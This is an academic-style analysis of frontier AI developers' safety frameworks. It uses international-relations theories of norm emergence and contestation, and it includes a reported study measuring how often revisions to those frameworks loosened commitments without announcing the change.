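# Norm contestation and the erosion of frontier AI developers' safety commitments

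## Developer safety commitments and the life cycle of norms

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, a dozen of these companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), each framework defines levels of dangerous capability, commits the developer to tests that show whether a model has reached one, and specifies what happens if it has. The frameworks focus on severe dangers, such as a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon.

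At first, no law required AI developers to make safety commitments. A few companies made them voluntarily, others followed, and the European Union and California later wrote parts of the practice into law. Political scientists call a standard that spreads through a group this way a norm, and they have a widely used model of how norms spread.

### How norms spread

The model comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which uses a definition already agreed on in the field, that a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" implies a shared judgement about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave, so breaking a norm draws disapproval. Following it draws praise or, once the norm is long established, no reaction.

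Nobody can observe a judgement of that sort directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications it prompts. Their example is the United States in the 1990s, which repeatedly explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. They also keep the norm separate from the conduct it is supposed to influence, because otherwise they could not ask whether the norm had changed anything. An AI company's published promise is therefore evidence of a norm, but what the company does when the promise becomes hard to keep is a separate question.

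Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's life into three stages. In the first, **emergence**, a few people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade everyone else. For example, after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant helped found the organisation that became the Red Cross and campaigned for the neutrality of medics and the wounded in war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and usually formal rules, because rules settle what the norm is and what counts as breaking it.

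If norm entrepreneurs persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that scholars had no theory of why norms tip, but offered two tentative hypotheses. The first is that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm. The second is that it matters which states adopt it, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states. By May 1997 some 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, and by the end of that year 124 had joined the treaty, even though the United States stayed out.

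The second stage is the **cascade**, when persuasion gives way to something closer to peer pressure, which Finnemore and Sikkink call socialisation. Norm leaders praise states that conform and censure those that do not, and states join because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. Adoption can speed up sharply, as it did with women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted in the eight decades to 1930 and about forty-eight more adopted in the next two decades.

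In the third stage, **internalisation**, actors take the norm for granted. For example, few people now debate whether women should vote. Conformity becomes nearly automatic, largely through professional training and habit.

This model describes states. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that legal scholars had found similar cascades within countries, and they mentioned the end of duelling among gentlemen of the American South, so there is some basis for applying the model to companies, though only by analogy. Unlike states, which are numerous and mostly permanent, frontier developers are few, come and go, and compete for the same customers.

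### The if-then commitment

Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls the central promise of a safety framework an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary to meet that condition.

One capability threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from May 2025, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold as an example of this kind of commitment. If a model turns out to have that ability, the developer must tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model, and monitor use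 in real time. Tighter security is needed because anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the other safeguards.

A well-built commitment of this kind therefore requires measuring both a model's danger and the protection its safeguards provide. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal as a pair of thresholds: when a model reaches the danger threshold, its safeguards must reach the protection threshold, and if they cannot, the developer pauses until they can. Some developers have already carried out the first half of this mechanism. According to Bengio and colleagues, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

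If-then commitments have a political advantage. As the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out, people who disagree about whether severe AI risks are close can still agree on what should happen if they arrive. A sceptic who expects no model to reach the threshold gives up nothing by signing. But this also means that wide adoption in the early years, when the threshold was hypothetical, is rather weak evidence of who would comply once a model reached it.

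### From the White House to Seoul

The first collective promise came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven US companies. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), the first of the eight commitments was internal and external red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, in areas that included biological and cyber threats. The commitments would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They did not specify a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

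That idea arrived two months later, when Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), the concept of a frontier safety policy had been introduced earlier that year by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In its history of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) says it wanted an "exportable" approach that others could draw on when writing their own policies. This is textbook norm entrepreneurship, though Anthropic was also one of the companies the norm would bind. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of 2023, and by September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment counted three relatively detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

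The United Kingdom and South Korea then announced at the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 May 2024, that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. All sixteen committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The reactions collected in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) are close to what the life-cycle model predicts at a tipping point. Amazon's head of public policy, David Zapolsky, spoke of an effort "to establish global norms". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the companies now agreed on basic safety standards, which would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

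Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no such framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

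Twelve of twenty is well past a third, so on a simple count the norm had tipped, but that count may mislead because the twenty selected themselves and nobody has an agreed list of all the developers who ought to be in the denominator. The number has also stopped growing. Zhu's corpus, published in September 2026, still covers twelve developers, whereas in a cascade adoption should be speeding up. The idea of a critical state also matters more here than it did for land mines. If the purpose is to stop anyone from releasing a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon, then every developer able to build such a model is critical, and no Chinese developer is among the twelve.

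### Five prescriptions

The discussion so far has treated "the norm" as a single thing, a habit Finnemore and Sikkink warn against. They say scholars slip into talking of sovereignty or slavery as if each were one norm, when each is a collection of norms whose mix changes over time. The Seoul text, in AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains at least five separate prescriptions.

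| Prescription | What the Seoul text asks of a developer | How far it had spread by December 2025, from METR's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks | 12 of 20 signatories |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | 9 of 12 frameworks give the timing or frequency of tests; 7 promise tests that draw out a model's full abilities |
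| Name thresholds | Set out the level at which a risk would be intolerable | 9 of 12 have capability thresholds |
| Hold a model back when safeguards fall short | Do not develop or deploy it if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold | 9 of 12 have conditions for halting deployment, 8 for halting development |
| Disclose results and changes | Be publicly transparent about implementation, and explain changes of approach | 12 of 12 have a policy on updates; no count for results |

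The fourth prescription is the pause commitment, which has two parts, halting deployment and halting development. A company can refuse to release a model but keep training it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Only six of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting both. Amazon's and xAI's cover only deployment, Magic's and NVIDIA's cover only development, and Cohere's covers neither.

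Each of the twelve companies adopted some of the prescriptions and not others. In another example of this, Naver's framework specifies when the company will withhold a system, but METR does not find capability thresholds in it.

Commitments to publish, test and pause will probably keep changing separately because they burden developers to very different degrees. Publishing a document takes staff time and earns some goodwill. Testing takes more resources, but the developer learns something useful about its own product. Holding back a finished model can mean losing revenue and falling behind competitors. Legal pressure is also uneven. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers write the framework themselves. A company could therefore issue a longer policy with more test results and, in the same revision, weaken the clause on pausing. That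 revision would not change a count of frameworks, though it would look like a retreat to someone who read only the pause clause.

METR's counts record only whether an element is present, which is a low bar. Stelling and colleagues used a stricter test, scoring the same twelve developers against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their criticism of the wording is more telling. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify even decisions as large as a pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitment. Finnemore and Sikkink report a common finding that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective than vague ones. By that standard, the pause commitment was weaker from the start than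 its wide adoption suggests.

Developers also revise their policies. The counts above are based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, and METR's *Published company policies* shows that the company has since reached version 3.4. Revising a policy does not in itself break a promise, because the Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches evolve, provided they said so publicly and gave reasons. An unexplained change would count against them under the fifth prescription.

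### Movement in the other direction

The life cycle model describes how norms gain acceptance. Finnemore and Sikkink say that completing the cycle is not inevitable, but the failures they have in mind are norms that never reach the tipping point. A norm that passes it may become the prevailing standard against which newer norms compete. They do not describe how such a norm could lose acceptance, and other scholars have supplied theories of decline.

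One could describe the erosion of a norm as the same stages in reverse. People would again dispute a practice that everyone had taken for granted. In a reverse cascade, companies would drop a commitment, and their peers would either not object or do the same. Eventually, a developer could release a model without the promised safeguards and feel no need to explain why.

The early steps of such a retreat closely resemble ordinary behavior under a norm. Companies that accept a commitment still argue about whether it applies to a given model, which is different from arguing that it should bind nobody. The land-mine test is also ambiguous here. A developer that weakens its pause commitment and publishes several pages of reasons is promising less than before, but the explanation shows that it still thinks it owes one. It is unclear whether the norm is then in decline or still constrains developers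 to some degree.

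## Two kinds of challenge to a norm, and how robustness is judged

Scholars have long disagreed about whether open argument harms a norm. Many who use the life-cycle model assume that it does. They think a norm is strongest when nobody discusses it, so a public challenge does some damage even if the norm's defenders win. Others, among them the political scientist Antje Wiener, see argument as a normal and often useful part of living with a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, observed that neither camp could say when argument strengthens a norm and when it weakens one. They answer that the effect depends on what the argument is about.

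### Application and validity

People who accept a norm still have to work out whether it covers the case in front of them and what it requires there. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call disagreement of this kind **applicatory contestation**. In **validity contestation**, people disagree over whether the norm should govern such cases at all. (In 2013 they called this "justificatory" contestation, but "validity" is the term in their later work.)

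The dispute over generic HIV drugs shows the difference. *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017) reports that most critics of the patent rules wanted a broader exemption for countries in a health emergency. They accepted that patents apply to medicines but disputed when, which is applicatory contestation. A critic who thought international patent rights should not exist would have been contesting their validity.

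The distinction comes from discourse theory, particularly the work of Jürgen Habermas and the legal philosopher Klaus Günther, who built on the theory in 1988. The theory holds that a norm binds people because they could all accept it in open argument, and only secondarily because somebody enforces it. Günther separated arguments that justify a norm from arguments about how to apply it. When people justify a norm, they ask what they can expect of one another regardless of any particular situation, and the norm passes only if everyone could agree to it in principle. When they apply a norm, they take it as given and ask how well it fits all the relevant features of the situation. Nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every situation, so even a perfectly justified norm will produce arguments about application.

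Such arguments can strengthen a norm by making it more precise. In 2005, UN members adopted the responsibility to protect, the principle that states must protect their people from atrocities such as genocide, and that other states must step in when one massively fails to. When Myanmar's military government refused foreign help after a cyclone, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, called for the principle to apply. Other governments rejected the idea, but nobody in the dispute denied that states owe their people protection. The argument established that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters unless the government is itself responsible for massive harm to its population.

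This is a favourable reading, since the principle also ended up narrower. The international commission that proposed it in 2001 had included natural disasters, set criteria for using force and asked the permanent members of the Security Council to refrain from vetoes. Governments dropped all of this to reach agreement in 2005. Jarvis (2025), writing about Brazil and the same principle, argues that efforts to build consensus can harm a norm's status and effectiveness. One reason is that a compromise acceptable to every government may require very little of them.

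Validity contestation weakens a norm differently. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as most people comply and people still describe non-compliance as non-compliance. A single violation need not weaken the norm, and may even strengthen it if the violator claims an exception or others condemn the act. But if enough members of the group doubt that the obligation exists, they stop condemning violations. Violators then face little penalty, so more members break the norm.

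Disputes over how to apply a norm can also weaken it if they never end, because nobody can then tell what the norm requires. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more of these disputes over vague norms and duties to act than over precise norms and duties to refrain. By that reasoning, the commitment to pause should cause less dispute than the commitment to test, because it is a duty to refrain, though its hedged wording makes disputes more likely.

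Wiener takes a more positive view of contestation in general. Wiener (2007) argues that a contested norm is likely to cause conflict, but that contestation is also necessary for establishing that the norm is legitimate. People who challenge a norm have to discuss what it claims, and may come to adopt it as their own. Wiener adds that institutions must give the people affected a regular place to argue. Otherwise the more powerful group tends to dominate, or the conflict deepens. Wiener (2017), in *Agency of the governed in global international relations*, therefore treats access to regular negotiations about norms as the crucial issue.

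Wolff and Zimmermann (2016), in *Between Banyans and battle scenes*, object that Wiener and like-minded scholars mostly imagine contestation as a path to inclusive dialogue, and either leave out fundamental conflicts over norms or treat them as undesirable. The objection matters for AI because some critics of safety commitments are not trying to improve them. Wiener's condition also matters, because a developer revising its own voluntary framework need not listen to the people who would suffer if the revision turned out badly.

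### Four indicators of robustness

To test any of this, researchers need a way to tell whether a norm has weakened. In a 2019 article, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann called a norm robust if people accept it in argument (its validity) and it guides behaviour (its facticity). *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026), an entry in a political science reference work, lists the article's four indicators of robustness. The right-hand column of the table below applies each one to frontier developers.

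| Indicator | What it covers | Evidence to look for among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Acceptance of the norm in treaties or in argument | Developers still endorse the commitment in frameworks, joint statements and public debate |
| Third-party reactions to violations | Sanctions and other responses by those who did not commit the violation | Rival developers, governments, employees or customers object when a developer breaks or weakens a promise |
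| Compliance | Behaviour consistent with the norm, and how far it has spread | Developers run the promised tests and hold models back when safeguards fall short |
| Implementation | Incorporation into institutions | Laws, contracts and internal procedures give the promise force, for example by letting somebody stop a release |

The first two concern acceptance and the last two concern conduct, and either can change without the other. A developer might defend its commitments while missing its own testing deadlines. Another might stop believing that it owes anyone its test results but keep testing every model because the tests are useful.

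Researchers have not agreed on these indicators. Assessments of norm robustness vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions, according to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review of the debate. Some of the disagreement about whether AI safety commitments have eroded probably also comes from differences in how people assess robustness.

Judging a norm's robustness also requires deciding whose acceptance counts. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, a study of international criminal law, recommend looking at the beliefs, rhetoric and actions of a wide range of important actors, including non-state ones. For the commitments discussed here, the norm directly binds the developers, but governments, investors and employees also matter because they can make it easier or harder for developers to break a promise.

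### Six disputed norms

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough test of the theory and compares six cases. Four are contemporary norms: the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the ban on commercial whaling, and the duty, embodied in the International Criminal Court (ICC), to prosecute the worst international crimes. The other two are historical cases, the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy merchants.

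The method is clearest for torture and the ICC, which three of the five authors revisited in a later article, *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff 2024). It first defines each norm's core claims as they stood when states formally adopted it, then classifies what governments said about the norm, using debates in international organisations, newspapers and diplomatic records. A government that denies that a practice amounts to torture, or complains of double standards, is contesting application. Because the ban on torture has no exceptions, a government that wants one for wartime, or puts state security above the ban, is contesting validity. For the ICC, a complaint that the court picks its cases unfairly contests application, while exempting a group of people from prosecution or rejecting the court as colonial contests validity.

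*International Norm Disputes* found that a norm is likely to weaken when challengers contest its core claims, but stays robust when they contest how it applies, unless that contestation becomes permanent.

**Whaling** followed the first path. The International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium in 1982, and at first governments mainly argued about its exemptions. Japan, for example, worked hard to show that its "scientific" whaling was legal. But the moratorium's supporters had presented it as a temporary precaution while scientists were unsure how many whales were left. When several populations, including minke whales, turned out not to be endangered, anti-whaling states blocked or delayed proposals to relax the ban. During the 1990s, more and more governments rejected the ban itself, and some saw it as a Western movement's attempt to decide what the rest of the world may eat. In 2006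 they won a majority for a resolution against it, but not the three-quarters majority needed to change the rules.

Whaling did not increase dramatically, at least up to 2013, when Deitelhoff and Zimmermann described the case. Norway and Iceland had resumed commercial hunting on a small scale, and demand for whale meat was falling anyway. The norm had lost acceptance faster than compliance, so someone who tracked only the number of whales killed would have missed most of the change.

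The dispute over the ICC also began with application. After the court's prosecutor sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2008, the African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case, as the court's statute allows. The Council only took note of the request. Kenya and the African Union then proposed letting the General Assembly suspend cases when the Council fails to act, but that proposal also failed. Some governments then accused the court of hunting Africans, and in 2016 the African Union called on its members to leave.

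Burundi is the only African state that has left the International Criminal Court, so the norm looks robust if judged by membership. But compliance and third-party reactions had both failed. Al-Bashir travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment, only Botswana and Malawi officially threatened to arrest him, and African governments rarely criticised his hosts.

The **torture** case had a different outcome. During its "war on terror", the United States challenged the ban's validity as well as its application, according to Lesch and colleagues' classification. The challenge escalated from 2002 to 2006 and had virtually disappeared by 2008, without winning over many other governments. Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an attack on a norm's validity can also rally its defenders. Challenges to validity therefore seem to weaken a norm mainly when they spread among those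 the norm binds.

For the contemporary norms, *International Norm Disputes* suggests that whether governments thought international institutions had treated them fairly helped determine which disputes turned into attacks on validity. African governments used the proper channels without success. The United States defended itself before the Committee against Torture, a body of independent experts that reviews every member state on the same terms. The committee rejected its arguments, but the United States kept taking part. Perceived fairness was only one influence among several, since US allies were also critical and officials within the intelligence agencies had begun to doubt that the methods worked.

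In the historical cases, the outcome depended on the relative power of the challengers. This qualifies the 2019 article, which, as Dal Mastio and Panizza summarise it, gave more weight to how well institutions support a norm than to who attacks it. Procedural fairness can matter only where there are procedures, and frontier AI has few shared institutions and a handful of very powerful companies, so the historical cases may be the better guide.

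Six cases cannot show how often the pattern holds. The theory's cause and effect also overlap. If a norm's robustness consists partly in people accepting it in argument, then growing rejection in argument is by definition a loss of robustness. It would be more informative to find that rejection in argument comes before a decline in compliance, but the whaling case had not shown this by 2013. It is therefore worth noting whether AI developers change their words or their conduct first.

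### Where the distinction is hard to draw

Challengers do not always say which norm they are challenging. The American defence of "enhanced interrogation" is the standard example. Between 2002 and 2008 the CIA held 119 people at secret sites and subjected 39 of them to these techniques, which included waterboarding and sleep deprivation. President George W. Bush said "This country doesn't torture" and never asked for the right to do so. Justice Department lawyers examined the Convention against Torture in detail and concluded that the techniques complied with it.

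The lawyers reached that conclusion by narrowing the ban. They argued that pain counted as torture only if it accompanied injury on the scale of death or organ failure, and that the president's wartime powers put him beyond international law. They also argued that humanitarian law did not protect "enemy combatants" and that human rights law did not cover places such as Guantanamo Bay. Each claim looks like a question about application, but together they meant that the ban forbade very little in the situation the lawyers were writing about. Lesch and colleagues therefore treat the whole argument as a disguised attack on validity.

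A developer could do something similar by accepting that it must pause at a threshold and then defining the threshold so that no model it plans to build could reach it. But the analogy is limited, because the torture ban is absolute, whereas pause commitments had conditions from the start. Lesch and colleagues can therefore treat any emergency exception as an attack on the ban, but adding a condition to a pause commitment does not automatically amount to rejecting it. That depends on how much the commitment still requires after the change.

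Lesch and colleagues define contestation as open questioning in discourse, but other researchers include behaviour that implies a different view of what a norm means or how much it matters. Behaviour is harder to interpret than words. If a company skips a test it promised and says nothing, it may have decided that such promises are foolish or that the model was too similar to an old one to need testing, or it may just be late. Each case is a failure of compliance, but observers cannot tell from the omission alone which one it is.

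How the company and others respond to a missing test is more revealing than the omission itself. As with the American excuses over land mines, a company that apologises for the omission or conceals it is behaving as though it still owed the test. But if competitors and governments notice the omission and do not object, the norm has weakened, regardless of what the company was thinking.

The theory's largest gap here is that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann based it on states that share a treaty. A government that wants to change the whaling ban must persuade three-quarters of the commission, so it has to argue its case in front of opponents. A developer can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, so it can change an inconvenient threshold without a public dispute about whether a model has crossed it.

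This gives less reason to expect disputes over application to be healthy. Such disputes strengthen a norm because people who accept it argue with one another and settle what it means for everyone. When a company decides alone that a model falls below its threshold, it clarifies its own promise at most, and outsiders may learn nothing. The voluntary commitments also have no body that can rule on contested points. The same was true of whaling, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give this as one reason that dispute turned into an attack on the ban.

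A practical remedy is to use a fixed standard. Lesch and colleagues judge each statement against the core claims that states originally adopted, and the Seoul commitments can serve the same purpose for AI. A developer that has deleted a promise from its framework still complies fully with the latest version, but comparing it with what the developer signed in Seoul shows that its position has changed.

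### A coding rule

These points give a rule for classifying what developers and their critics say and do:

1. Identify which of the five Seoul prescriptions is in dispute, and what it asks of a developer.
2. Ask whether the speaker accepts that the prescription would bind developers in some situation. If so, the dispute is applicatory. If the speaker rejects it for every situation, the dispute is about validity.
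3. Ask whether that situation could realistically arise. If the speaker's reading leaves nothing that would ever trigger the duty, treat the dispute as one about validity, whatever the wording.
4. If a developer departs from a prescription without explaining itself, record a failure of compliance. Classify it as contestation by conduct only once a later explanation, or a consistent pattern, shows what the developer rejects.

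Somebody might make any of three statements about the pause commitment. The easiest to classify is "this model is below the threshold". This is applicatory contestation, because the speaker accepts that a model above the threshold would have to wait and disputes only whether this one qualifies. It is useful if the company publishes test results that others can check. It would fail the third step if the company had no test that could show a model to be above the threshold.

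"No company should promise to pause" is just as clear in the other direction, because it leaves no situation in which a developer should make the commitment. An opponent of all restraint could say it, but so could someone who wants dangerous models held back and thinks pausing is so important that governments should order it rather than leave it to companies. Zimmermann and colleagues note that people who attack one norm's validity are often building support for an alternative. Neither statement concerns the separate commitments to publish a framework and to test.

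The claim "no company should promise to pause alone" is hard to classify. The speaker would accept a pause if the other developers joined, so by the second step this is a dispute about application. But the Seoul text makes no exception for a developer whose rivals carry on, and the speaker would have no obligation to pause as long as any rival continued. By the standard that Lesch and colleagues use for torture, this would be an attack on validity, because it exempts a whole class of situations in advance.

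Which kind of challenge this is depends on the third step. If the speaker names the companies that would have to join, says how anyone could verify that they had, and works towards such an agreement, the commitment has become conditional and could still bind. If the speaker leaves "alone" undefined, so that one holdout anywhere in the world cancels the duty, the statement amounts in practice to "no company should promise to pause". The same words can therefore be either kind of challenge, which matters a good deal for judging Anthropic's removal of its own pause commitment.

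## How framework revisions weaken commitments, and how much goes unannounced

When a developer loosens a promise by rewriting its framework, people are more likely to notice and object if the developer describes the change well. To test how far developers have kept their Seoul promise to explain such changes, Zhu compared successive versions of their frameworks, one commitment at a time.

### Ways to loosen a promise

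A developer can delete a commitment, replace its verb with a weaker one, narrow what it covers, drop a number that outsiders could have checked, or move the commitment to another document. The table gives an example of each from the texts Zhu compared.

| Change | Earlier text | Later text | Did the developer announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Anthropic will keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards than its baseline (RSP 2.2) | Nothing (RSP 3.0) | No |
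| Weaker verb | Google DeepMind's safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming (version 2.0) | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" (version 3.0) | Not fully |
| Narrower scope | Meta's framework covers models that match or exceed the frontier (version 1.1) | It covers only models that exceed it (new file, still labelled 1.1) | No |
| Lost number | Naver aims to evaluate systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold (2024) | Naver assesses systems before and after launch (version 2.0) | Yes |
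| Relocation | Anthropic plans security audits, with testing by renowned outside experts (RSP 2.2) | Security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" (a separate compliance document) | No |

Of the five commitments, the one moved to the compliance document is the hardest to judge. Anthropic still commits to independent review of its security, but the new passage leaves out the sampling-based audit of whether the controls worked, which the old text called for.

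Developers can also weaken what they commit to do after a bad test result. Under its first framework, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Under version 2, from April 2026, it may deploy such a model if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta stated this plainly in its change log.

Anthropic was less open about a similar change in October 2024. Its first RSP committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In version 2.0, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for example with simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.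 Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training in some cases until its security was adequate, but the general promise had already shrunk sixteen months before the company openly gave up its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

### How Zhu measured silence

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, including nine files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Those seven had made nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. Five of the other seven revisions were by Anthropic and came with a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit), and Zhu counted these as fully disclosed.

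Zhu analyzed individual commitments, defined as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". The twelve comparisons produced 710 commitments. Zhu classified each commitment in the older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated in the newer one, and also recorded commitments that the newer version added. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is involved, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. A change that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another counted as a weakening.

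Zhu then classified each change by what readers could learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement post. A change was announced if the account showed which commitment had changed and in which direction, partially announced if it named only the commitment or its general class, and silent if readers could not learn even that. Microsoft, for example, partially announced a change to how often it discusses improving its framework. It used to promise a discussion every six months and now promises one at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", but readers cannot tell from this whether the discussions became more or less frequent.

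This gives two versions of the silent revision rate:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Zhu counted 86 material changes in Anthropic's move from RSP 2.2 to 3.0, of which 56 loosened a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one. A reader of Anthropic's roughly 14,000-word account of the revision could identify 28 of the changes fully, 31 partially and 27 not at all. The share of changes that went unannounced is therefore 31% (27 of 86) on the lenient measure, or 67% (58 of 86) on the strict measure, which includes the partially identifiable changes.

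The 28 announced changes include the most important one, the end of the unilateral pause, which Anthropic explained at length. It was much less open about the smaller changes. For example, it only partially announced a change to when it must test a model thoroughly. The old policy required this after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic announced a new schedule of risk reports every three to six months but did not mention that it had removed the old trigger. The 67% rate counts every material change equally, so it does not measure how much of what mattered went unannounced.

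### What the count found

Developers gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. In the table, "loosened" covers commitments that a developer weakened, removed or relocated.

| Revision | Material changes | Loosened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
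| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 392 material changes in these revisions, 252 (64%) were unannounced on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. These totals exclude xAI's 88 material changes because it never published an account of any of its four revisions. Counting them as unannounced would raise the strict figure to about 71%.

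Across all twelve revisions, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) loosened them by weakening, removing or relocating them. Loosening changes were not the majority in three revisions: Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 (38%), Meta's revision (46%), and xAI's December 2025 update, which made only four changes to existing text. Dropping any one developer from the data leaves the overall share between 67% and 78%.

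The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that developers added, a third of them in Meta's revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, loosenings would make up slightly less than half of all material changes. That would be generous to developers, because a new sentence saying what a company "may" do also counts as an added commitment. The frameworks grew while many of their existing commitments became weaker, as one would expect if the prescriptions in the Seoul text are changing separately.

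Developers were less clear about loosening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of loosenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The gap appears within seven of the eight revisions, though some contain only two or four strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the shares are nearly equal, at 33% of loosenings and 30% of strengthenings. Developers were about as likely to omit a loosening entirely as a strengthening, but they were more often vague about the loosenings they did mention.

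The coding is the study's main weakness. Only Zhu checked it by hand. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and did the reliability checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied. The models agreed closely on which changes were material and in which direction. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and their agreement with Zhu's codes on this question was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

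After Zhu re-examined the rows on which the coders had disagreed, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate is therefore safer to rely on, but it also depends on how finely one divides a text into commitments. It dropped to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced.

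Eight revisions are also too few to say much about differences between developers. Zhu had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual. Companies in other industries may be just as vague when they revise their safety policies.

### Why accounts miss so much

A longer explanation does not seem to help much. Anthropic's 14,000 words left a larger share of changes unannounced than OpenAI's changelog of about 2,000. The strict rate was 70% for explanations in continuous prose and 61% for lists, but that gap could easily be chance. The rate was more closely related to the number of separate items a developer listed, although eight revisions are too few to establish this firmly.

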